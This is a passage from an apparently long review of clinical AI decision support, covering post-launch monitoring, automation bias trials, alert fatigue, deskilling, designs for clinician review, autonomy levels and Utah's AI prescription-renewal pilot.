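Clinics may have to wait months for final outcomes. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) suggests also tracking an earlier outcome, such as survival at 5 days for a model that predicts survival at 30 days. A depression clinic could check scores at week four instead of waiting until week twelve. Missing questionnaires and clinician overrides, which *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) also recommends tracking, can reveal a problem within days.

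There is little agreement on how to test a system before or after it enters care. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found 39 relevant sources, of which a third were opinion papers or narrative reviews and another third were simulations. Only one was a guideline, and it gave limited advice on what to measure.

### Differences between groups of patients

An average can hide poor performance in a minority of patients. If one group accounts for four fifths of failures, and a system catches 80% of the failures in that group but 50% in everyone else, its overall sensitivity is 74%.

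Wong and colleagues compared the new Epic model's AUC by age, sex, race and ethnicity. The AUC varied with how common sepsis was in each group, but they saw no sign that the model was especially bad for any group. This is reassuring for large groups but much less so for small ones. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, for example, only 30 Asian patients had sepsis, so a measured sensitivity of 60% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

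The definition of sepsis could also hide a difference in accuracy between groups. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated counted as not having it. If doctors miss sepsis more often in one group, a model that makes the same mistake would look accurate for that group. Having physicians review a sample of records from each group might fix this, but adding more patients wouldn't.

### Oversight after launch

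Someone has to review these figures and act on them, but published studies rarely describe who does. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. None reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the system after deployment, although nearly all of the projects had involved doctors in development and testing. Yesil doesn't name the review or its authors, which makes the finding hard to check. Yesil also concludes that oversight disappears once software goes live, but the review can't show this, because a hospital may supervise its software without publishing how it does so.

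Other reviews reached similar conclusions, though. Chen and colleagues found that only 3 of the 106 trials they reviewed reported any ongoing monitoring of the system's performance. Evans (2026) examined 32 frameworks for developing and evaluating decision support, and none suggested involving clinicians in monitoring after launch. Hospitals that follow published guidance could therefore easily leave clinicians out of this monitoring.

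The first year probably needs the closest attention. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), 60 of the 950 AI devices that American regulators had authorised by November 2024 were later recalled, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. At a minimum, a clinic could name one clinician to read a sample of recommendations and overrides every month, with the authority to switch the system off. This reading could catch errors that accuracy figures alone would not reveal, such as AI Consult's misreading of "fair general condition".

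### When the software changes

Developers may update their software several times during a single trial. The argument for a new trial after each update is that the old one tested a particular combination of software, instructions and staff. A new version may flag different patients or word its advice differently, and clinicians may respond to it differently. Better predictions also don't guarantee better health, as the Berkshire trial of internet therapy showed.

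The case against is partly about time and money. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* (2026) describes clinical validation as slow and expensive. The Medical Republic's *How the TGA can enable safe AI in healthcare*, an opinion piece, cites industry discussions suggesting that regulatory assessment in Australia can take 12 to 16 months per feature, so that some tools would be out of date before approval. Industry has an interest in overstating these delays, but a trial like Karolinska's can take even longer.

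Small improvements between versions are also hard to detect. If a new version improves patients' scores by a tenth of a standard deviation more than the old one, a trial would need about 3,100 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few developers could afford one that large for every update, and patients would keep getting the worse version until the trial ended.

A new trial for every update is therefore too much to ask, but some updates need one. If developers retrain a model on more recent patients without changing its inputs, advice or instructions, a test on held-out records followed by a period in silent mode should usually be enough. The four hospital systems in the Epic study ran the old version silently after switching to the new one. Running the new version silently before the switch would have been better, because its alerts couldn't have affected the results.

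If an update recommends new treatments, covers a new kind of patient or lets the software act without a clinician's approval, the old trial provides little evidence about the updated system. Replacing the language model inside a tool like AI Consult is closer to this kind of update than to routine retraining, because it can change the advice for every condition at once. Developers could first have clinicians grade the new model's answers to a stored set of cases. They could then release it to every clinic in random order over several months, using the clinics still waiting as the comparison group.

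## Why do clinicians accept wrong advice and dismiss right advice?

Even a well-tested system gives some bad advice, so its value depends partly on whether clinicians can tell good advice from bad. Experiments suggest they often can't. Wrong advice leads many of them away from a correct decision, and a lot of right advice doesn't change their decisions.

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which the clinician follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. The doctor in the opening example would have made an error of commission by raising the dose without asking about the tablets. If the software had wrongly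 marked the woman as on track and the doctor had renewed her prescription without questioning this, that would have been an error of omission.

Nearly all the experiments test errors of commission, because it is easy to show someone a wrong answer and see what they do. Errors of omission may matter more for software meant to detect stalled progress. A therapist who relied on the algorithm in the Swedish adolescent trial would have had no reason to look again at the six non-responders it missed, and a green rating from the Karolinska tool even means that the therapist should spend less time on the patient.

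### Wrong advice from a language model

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All of the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The other half got the recommendations unaltered.

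Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from graded the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

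These averages include the three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians who got wrong advice in the other cases still diagnosed about 62% of those cases correctly. They rejected or never read much of the bad advice, but they made roughly four times as many wrong diagnoses as the other group.

The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice. A physician who couldn't have solved a case unaided would score lower with wrong advice than with right advice, even if the wrong advice had no influence. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the training helped, though it does show that the training didn't solve the problem.

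Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any inaccurate information has this effect. If they are right, the trial measured how easily bad advice misleads doctors, and automation had little to do with it. To test this, a third group could read the same flawed recommendations attributed to an experienced colleague. If that group did just as badly, the advice coming from a machine would not explain the result. A fourth group with no advice would show how much of the gap between the original two groups came from flawed advice making doctors perform worse.

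*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) made nearly this comparison in an older experiment with chest X-rays. It gave 265 physicians eight X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the eight suggestions were wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but half the physicians believed it came from an AI system and half believed it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice made both groups much less accurate, and the supposed source made no clear difference to accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from AI, but they followed it about as often.

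The objection therefore looks largely right for that kind of advice, though there is some room for doubt. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up that used correct advice, found that physicians were more accurate when they thought the advice came from AI, which suggests that they relied on it a little more. Gaube and colleagues used short written suggestions, and a language model's fluent, confident prose might be more persuasive, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly.

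The size of the effect matters more to patients than what it is called. A mistake in software can reach every clinic that uses it, whereas a colleague's mistake usually affects only a few patients. But if doctors are just as easily misled by colleagues, teaching them to distrust AI in particular may do little good.

Some clinicians are much harder to mislead than others. In the X-ray experiment, 28% of radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis both times they got wrong advice, and another 28% were right both times. Among internal and emergency medicine physicians, 42% were wrong both times and 17% were right both times. None of the traits the researchers measured, such as years of experience, predicted who would be misled.

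Experience helped only partly in a study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. The supposed AI system was right on the first ten images, to win the radiologists' trust, and then wrong on 12 of the next 40. When it was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A clinic that has used a system for a year without noticing a mistake may have come to trust it in a similar way.

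### Warnings and explanations

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, June 2026) reported a trial of a remedy for automation bias. The researchers gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians also got a nudge, a prompt meant to steer behaviour without forbidding anything. It told them how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and showed a score and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three language models from different families.

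Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), a useful gain from something a computer can produce automatically. But the trial can't separate the effects of the two parts, and physicians who follow the traffic light are still relying on a machine. The nudge works only as well as the three models that check the recommendations, and they may be better at spotting errors planted by a researcher than errors they would have made themselves. Red lights would also be false alarms more often in ordinary use, where far fewer than half of the recommendations should be wrong.

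Another approach is to have the software explain its advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. One group worked alone. The others got advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats, and the researchers did not correct its mistakes.

| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
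|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, with short reasons | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two columns depend on whether the explanation itself was correct.

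Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians catch the model's errors. Radiologists did follow wrong advice less often with step-by-step reasoning than with the ranked list, but about as often as with a bare diagnosis, so its advantage over the bare diagnosis must have come mostly from something else. GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step, and radiologists were slightly more willing to follow it when it was right. The format still mattered after the researchers adjusted for the model's accuracy, but step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage when they looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format.

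The result for ranked lists is more worrying because treatment software often uses this format. In seven of the 20 cases, the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, and in three of those the right one was further down. Radiologists mostly chose the first one anyway. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five makes people feel it covers every possibility. A ranked list of antidepressants could similarly stop a doctor from considering psychotherapy or asking about missed tablets.

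Explanations of a system's advice do not consistently improve clinicians' performance. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 13 studies that measured this effect. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that explanations made performance worse. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

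### How physicians revise a decision

In these experiments, most clinicians saw the advice before making up their minds, but in practice a warning about a patient's progress often arrives after the clinician has chosen a treatment. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) studied whether physicians change a decision they have already made.

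Fifty American physicians watched a video of an actor describing chest pain. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, both using the same script. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about what to do. After each answer, they got advice from GPT-4 and could change their answer. The advice was prewritten for the first two questions and came through open chat for the last two. It raised the average score by about the same amount in both groups, from 47% to 65% for the white patient and from 63% to 80% for the Black patient.

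Much of the gain came from the first question. Only 12% of the physicians initially chose to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Most chose a stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have seen the patient again in a week.

The study had no group that answered a second time without help, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again. GPT-4 also had an advantage because it received a written note of a subtle abnormality that the physicians had to find themselves on a heart tracing. The researchers doubt this mattered much, since the patient's risk category would have been the same without the abnormality.

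The study shows that physicians will change their minds when given advice, which helps if the advice is good. But when the researchers gave ChatGPT the same case again in May 2024, it sometimes wrongly recommended the stress test. Physicians who switched to the right answer might have been just as willing to switch to this one. Because all the advice in the study was sound, the results can't show whether physicians used good judgement or simply deferred to the advice.

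### Right advice that makes no difference

In the experiment closest to a real change of treatment, clinicians both accepted wrong advice and dismissed right advice. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose an antidepressant for invented patients whose first drug had failed. Some scenarios included a recommendation that looked like the output of a machine learning model. The researchers had made up these recommendations, two right ones for every wrong one. Five experts had rated each drug for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1).

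Clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice. Wrong advice lowered this to 0.299, while right advice raised it only to 0.384, an increase that could be due to chance. Across all the scenarios with advice, they averaged 0.356, about the same as without it. If they had followed the advice every time, they would have scored 0.667.

The low scores without advice suggest that many working clinicians disagree with the five experts about which drug is best, so some of those who rejected the "right" advice may have had a sensible reason. Clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar with it. The extremely familiar group also chose worse drugs on average and were more confident in their choices.

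The same problem occurs with language models. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 50 physicians in which access to a chatbot didn't significantly improve diagnosis, although the chatbot did better on its own than the physicians did. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) offer one explanation in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, based on watching 12 clinicians work through complex cases. The clinicians gave the model plenty of detail, but then just scanned its answer for confirmation of what they already thought. Clinicians who read this way will miss most of the advice that could have changed their minds.

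Another explanation is algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a computer's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than one's own judgement. According to an August 2026 essay covered by Medical Economics, roughly 75% of studies on the topic have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. But aversion can't be the full explanation, since the radiologists who thought less of AI advice followed it anyway.

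### Alert fatigue and overrides

Outside experiments, clinicians usually receive right advice mixed in with a lot of useless advice. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug-interaction warnings. It also describes an academic medical centre where clinicians got an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of these clinically insignificant, which left about four significant alerts per admission. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it.

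Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two possible causes of alert fatigue. Clinicians may be overloaded with work and alerts, or they may have become desensitised after seeing the same alert so often that they stop reading it. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites research in which acceptance fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a visit. At that rate, a doctor who accepts 40% of alerts that arrive alone would accept 28% when there are two, and about 14% when there are four. Adding a useful alert can therefore make all the others less effective. False alarms also have a lasting effect because overriding alerts can become a habit, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* points out.

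*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) notes that an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified decision, so a high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians are tired or careless. The reasons doctors give can help distinguish these causes. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts (60%) about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 650 of those cases, they said they would measure the blood pressure again, review the patient's chart or discuss it with the patient. In most of the overrides, then, doctors were putting off the decision rather than rejecting the advice outright. The delay might have been good medicine or therapeutic inertia.

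Doctors seem to resist advice to change an existing treatment much more than advice about a new one. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes might make a common type of painkiller unsafe. Doctors accepted 63% of them, which is a high rate for drug alerts. They accepted 96% when the patient had no record of taking such a drug before, but 40% when the patient did. Some of the patients with a record had presumably taken the painkiller for years without trouble, which is a fair reason to override the warning.

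Acceptance rates can also mislead in the other direction, because clinicians would have done some of what the software recommends anyway. The best evidence comes from *Effectiveness of a Hospital-Based Computerized Decision Support System on Clinician Recommendations* (Moja, Polo Friz and colleagues, 2019), which tested a Finnish system called EBMEDS at an Italian general hospital. The system applied 262 rules, mostly about prescriptions, to 6,480 patients over 14 months. It generated reminders for every patient, but doctors saw them for only half.

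Doctors resolved 38.0% of the problems when they saw the reminder and 33.7% when it was hidden. Of the 5,475 problems they resolved after seeing a reminder, they would probably have resolved about 4,850 without it. The visible reminders therefore led to roughly four extra changes for every 100 reminders, or one for every five patients. Without the hidden reminders for comparison, the system would have seemed to change practice more than a third of the time. In-hospital deaths were 5.9% with visible reminders and 6.2% without, a difference that could easily be chance.

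The true effect may be somewhat larger, because the same doctors treated both groups and could have applied what they learned with one group to the other. The hospital also chose reminders that didn't interrupt the doctor, which are easier to ignore. But the benefit didn't fade over the 14 months, so growing alert fatigue can't explain why it was small. Moja and colleagues think too many of the reminders were clinically unimportant.

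### Loss of skill

Clinicians who rely on software for long enough might lose the ability to work without it, and therefore to notice when it is wrong. The evidence comes mainly from colonoscopy, where AI systems highlight possible polyps on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study in which doctors' detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics introduced AI. The study compared two periods rather than randomised groups, so changes in patients or workload could account for some of the fall.

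A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used an AI system. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before they used the system, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after the researchers took it away. After adjustment for differences between patients, the rates before and after were about the same. The six experienced doctors found polyps in about 27 to 28% of examinations throughout.

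For the experienced doctors, the results make a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely, although the two studies counted polyps differently. But the AI system hadn't helped these doctors, so they may never have depended on it. The result for the less experienced group is much less certain. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall to about 27% to a rise to about 39%. The doctors may also have used the system too little to lose a skill. They averaged only about 100 examinations each with it, or somewhat more in the experienced group.

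We can learn little from either study about choosing treatments. Hannan and colleagues showed that therapists are poor at predicting treatment failure, so they have little of that skill to lose. Their skill at working out why a patient has stopped improving is more at risk. A doctor who gets used to choosing from a list of drugs may ask fewer questions about side effects or missed tablets, but no trial has yet measured this.

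### From written cases to months of treatment

Most of this evidence is about diagnosis. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 36 tested diagnosis and three tested prescribing. Only two of the 45 took place in real clinics. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures of trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task often fail to show when advice is useful to clinicians.

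The finding that wrong advice can mislead trained clinicians almost certainly applies to treatment recommendations too. It appears in studies of X-rays, written cases and antidepressant choices, and in the review of AI Consult's first version, where Kenyan clinicians adopted some of the potentially harmful advice. Advice can also change individual treatment decisions substantially without changing the average. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, clinicians changed about half of their radiotherapy doses after seeing an AI system's advice, but most tests found no overall shift.

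The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to practice. In most of these experiments, the researchers made a quarter to a half of the advice wrong, and the clinicians knew nothing about the patient beyond a paragraph or an image. A therapist who has seen someone for ten weeks has far more information for recognising a bad suggestion, and the patient can object to it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no sign that physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes. They may have used their own judgement, or paid the chatbot little attention.

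Clinicians get more chances to correct a mistake over time, because another questionnaire or blood pressure reading is always due. But these results are weak feedback. Patients tend to change treatment when their scores are unusually bad, and unusually bad scores tend to improve whatever the doctor does. A doctor who follows wrong advice may therefore see the patient get a little better and trust the software more. A diagnostic experiment, by contrast, has a known right answer, even if the physician never learns it.

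The balance between accepting wrong advice and dismissing right advice is also likely to be different in long-term treatment. A physician with a written case has to give some answer, so the software's suggestion has an obvious use. In long-term treatment, the clinician can always carry on as before, which usually takes less effort. Clinicians put off most of the blood pressure changes and accepted far fewer warnings about drugs their patients had already taken, and correct advice about a second antidepressant barely helped them. When software recommends changing a treatment, clinicians probably ignore good advice more often than they accept bad advice, though accepting bad advice is probably more dangerous if the new treatment is hard to reverse.

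None of the experiments reviewed here followed clinicians through repeated decisions about the same patient while some of the advice was wrong. Researchers couldn't ethically plant errors in real care, but they could use simulated patients who return for several visits, with symptom scores that respond to each treatment. Clinicians would see right advice, wrong advice or none, and some patients would get worse without any warning from the software. Such a study could measure errors of omission and how many visits clinicians take to abandon a bad recommendation.

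## What makes human review of a recommendation effective?

The usual safeguard against bad advice is to require a clinician to approve each recommendation before the treatment changes. But clinicians often accept wrong recommendations and dismiss correct ones, so approval alone is a weak safeguard. Review helps most when the reviewer can learn something the software missed and has the time and authority to act on it.

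### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs the patient's data, the grounds for the advice, enough time, the skill to judge it and the power to refuse.

The data available to a reviewer are often less complete than they look. Some services that renew prescriptions rely on a dispensing record, which lists the drugs that pharmacies have supplied. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists information that such a record can omit, including blood tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and a doctor's decision to stop a drug. A reviewer with only this record can see that a patient collected her tablets every month, but not whether she took them or whether they helped.

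Showing clinicians the evidence behind a recommendation may not make their decisions more accurate. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested a system called AICare with 16 kidney and pregnancy specialists. It charts how a patient's risk has changed over several visits and lists the measurements behind each estimate. The clinicians reported less mental effort and more confidence when using it, but their accuracy stayed about the same. Greater confidence without greater accuracy is not clearly a benefit, although a study of 16 people could easily miss a moderate improvement in accuracy. Junior clinicians mostly used the system to organise their thinking and examined the underlying data less than senior ones did, so the evidence may go unchecked by the reviewers who are most likely to need it.

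Reviewers need enough time for the question at hand. Two minutes is enough to compare a dose with a blood test, but not to find out why a patient skips her tablets. Reviewers must also be able to reject a recommendation in practice. Karolinska therapists have to consult a supervisor before overriding a dark red rating, which is reasonable if the supervisor is easy to reach but otherwise discourages them from overriding it.

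### Four designs for review

Each of these designs guards against a different error, and each can cause a new one.

| Design | Error it targets | Error it may cause |
|---|---|---|
| A confirming click | An order goes out that no clinician has seen | Clinicians approve by habit |
| A written reason for refusing | Clinicians dismiss good advice without thinking | Accepting bad advice becomes the easier option |
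| A required assessment of the patient before any change | The software lacks a crucial fact | Good changes come late |
| A second clinician's approval | The first reviewer makes a mistake | Each reviewer relies on the other |

In the interview *Keeping Physicians in Charge of Oncology AI* (Gallagher and Blakely, 2026), the oncologist Johnetta Blakely argues that a doctor whose name and licence are on an order should be the one who places it. This is a good argument about responsibility, but it doesn't show that clicking to place the order helps doctors catch errors. Physicians in the automation bias experiments entered every answer themselves and still followed a lot of wrong advice.

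Doctors in the Boston blood pressure trial had to give a reason for declining an order, but half of the patients still got none of the recommended actions at that visit. These reasons can still help developers find gaps in the software's data, for example when many doctors enter "patient can't tolerate this drug." Asking for a short reason for accepting advice too would remove the incentive to agree just to avoid giving one, but it would take more time.

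Of the four designs, only a required assessment would reliably have uncovered the skipped tablets in the opening example. The insomnia trial, in which therapists phoned patients before adapting their treatment, provides some indirect support, but it can't show whether the calls prevented any bad changes.

A second clinician can catch a mistake that the first made through tiredness or too much trust in the system. If each reviewer independently misses 40% of wrong recommendations, the two together miss 16%. Their errors probably won't be independent, though, if both read the same persuasive explanation or if the second can see that the first has approved the recommendation.

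The value of a second review also depends on which cases the second clinician sees. Doctronic, a company whose software renews prescriptions in Utah, had its physicians review the software's decisions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the first physician agreed with 91% of the renewals the software recommended. A second physician reviewed the rest, and at least one of the two approved 97% of all the recommended renewals. This arrangement can correct a first reviewer who is too cautious, but not one who approves carelessly, because nobody rechecked the renewals the first physician approved. A fairer test would send the second physician a mixture of approvals and refusals without the first physician's verdict.

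All these studies tested a design alongside other changes, or tested something else entirely, so they can't show which of the four works best.

### The workload

If a clinic's software makes 200 recommendations a day and a clinician spends two minutes reviewing each, the reviews take 6 hours 40 minutes, leaving 80 minutes of an eight-hour day for patients. Requiring a second clinician's approval doubles the review time to 13 hours 20 minutes. A ten-minute call to every patient would take 33 hours 20 minutes, which is more than four clinicians' working days.

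Clinics can reduce this by reviewing only the recommendations above a risk threshold or a random sample. In the invented example below, 10 of the 200 recommendations are wrong, and the software ranks 7 of those among the 40 riskiest. Reviewers recognise 60% of the wrong recommendations they see.

| What the clinician reviews | Time per day | Wrong recommendations seen | Wrong recommendations caught |
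|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 6 h 40 min | 10 | 6 |
| The riskiest 40 | 1 h 20 min | 7 | 4.2 |
| A random 20 | 40 min | 1 | 0.6 |
| The riskiest 40 and a random 16 of the rest | 1 h 52 min | 7.3 | 4.4 |

The threshold gives 70% of the benefit of full review in 20% of the time, but it depends on the software identifying its own risky cases, and it misses errors caused by facts that aren't in the record. Jaiswal and colleagues make this point in a commentary quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026): "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." For example, the woman who skipped half her tablets would have looked like a low-risk case.

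Reviewing a random sample of recommendations prevents very few errors, but it can show how common they are. Reviewing 20 a day for 20 working days gives 400 cases, enough to estimate an error rate of 5% to within about two percentage points, if reviewers recognise the errors. Random sampling is much worse at finding rare dangers. If a clinic's system makes 200 recommendations a day and one in 1,000 is seriously harmful, it will produce a harmful one about every five working days. The sample will include one only about every 50 working days, by which time about ten will have gone out.

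Reviewing both the cases flagged by a threshold and a random sample is probably best for most clinics, because the random cases show what the threshold misses. The worst option may be to review every recommendation for only 30 seconds. At that rate, 200 recommendations take 1 hour 40 minutes, and the process still looks like full human review in an audit.

### Five levels of autonomy

How much review a system needs also depends on what it can do without a clinician. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, November 2026) proposed a five-level scale. The table applies it to high blood pressure.

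| Level | Name | Blood pressure example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The screen shows that readings have been above target for three months |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | A prompt suggests raising lisinopril from 5 mg to 10 mg |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The software prepares the 10 mg prescription, and the doctor must approve it before it goes out |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The software raises the dose itself, within limits set in advance |
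| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The software keeps choosing and revising drugs and doses as new readings arrive |

A blood pressure prompt is A0 if it recommends nothing and A1 if it makes a recommendation. A prepared prescription is A2. Automatic dose adjustment is A3 if it stays within fixed limits, and A4 if the software can change its own plan as the case develops.

Liu and Liu emphasise the boundary between A1 and A2, where the software starts to prepare actions that it could carry out, and the boundary between A2 and A3, where it starts to carry them out without a clinician authorising that particular case at the time. They also require the authorisation at A2 to be explicit and informed. A doctor who signs 40 prepared prescriptions at once without opening a record doesn't meet that condition, so a system classified as A2 can be close to A3 in practice.

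The scale rates each task in its workflow rather than a whole product, which is sensible because one program might only display a patient's kidney results but prepare their prescriptions. However, it measures who authorises an action, not how dangerous the action is. Software that books a routine blood test by itself is A3 and fairly harmless, while an A1 suggestion of the wrong chemotherapy dose could kill someone. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* instead proposes basing approval rules on clinical risk and leaving low-risk tasks, such as spotting missing tests, to the software. A clinic would need both ratings. Liu and Liu don't treat higher levels as a goal, and they say independent researchers still need to test whether different people would classify the same system the same way.

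### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing a move from A2 to A3. Since January 2026, residents have been able to ask Doctronic's software to renew any of about 190 medicines, for $4 a time. The state has waived some of its rules for the trial. The software can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug or change a treatment plan.

Renewing a prescription is still a treatment decision, because it continues the current drug. The list includes psychiatric medicines, so if the software's questions don't reveal that an antidepressant has stopped helping, the software could keep renewing it when the treatment should change. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the state's medical licensing board, told the Associated Press that patients' circumstances have often changed when he sees them after six months.

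In phase 1, a physician authorises every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. Accounts of the later phases differ. According to Nonalgorithmic, physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before renewal and the next 1,000 afterwards, and then the software calls a clinician only when its rules require it. Fierce Healthcare describes a second phase in which the company checks 10% of cases and a third phase in which it samples cases at random. In both accounts, clinicians would then review renewals after the software had acted. If the first 250 renewals in a group caused no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1.2%.

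Doctronic was still in phase 1 when Fierce Healthcare reported on it seven months after the launch, so the results to date can't show how well later review works.

In the first five months, Doctronic's software recommended renewal for 72% of requests. When it didn't, physicians agreed 69% of the time and considered it overly cautious in the rest. These judgements came from Doctronic's own physicians, which is a weakness. Nonalgorithmic, citing the Utah broadcaster KUER, reports 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, two physicians disagreed with the software over safety. If those 13 were among the completed renewals, they made up at least 2%. At that rate, a service handling 200 renewals a day would send out about four such disputed renewals daily once physicians stopped checking them beforehand.

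The company reports no adverse events. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also recorded no serious safety incidents in a status report roughly three months after launch, but it had no robust evidence of benefits. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's results for the state.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only once it was in place. On 20 April it called for the programme's suspension in a letter to the state, signed by 11 of its 14 members. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

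In May, the state's AI office considered requiring access to each patient's full medical record. It decided instead that Doctronic should encourage patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, and note the reason if they refused. The office's memorandum also proposes sensible new checks for several drugs still on the list for renewal. Patients on the blood thinner apixaban would answer questions about bleeding before every refill, see a physician at about day 90 and need current blood results on file. Patients on the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. These checks undercut one argument for not requiring full records, that the list already excluded the drugs for which records matter most.

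Utah widened the experiment in October 2026 by authorising software to issue first prescriptions for acne, with a doctor reviewing every case (KLIF, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*, 2026). Outside clinical and technical evaluators must also approve new proposals.

### Physician oversight of AMIE

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues at Google tested a version of AMIE that interviews patients by text without giving them individual medical advice. The software then writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician later reads these alongside the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

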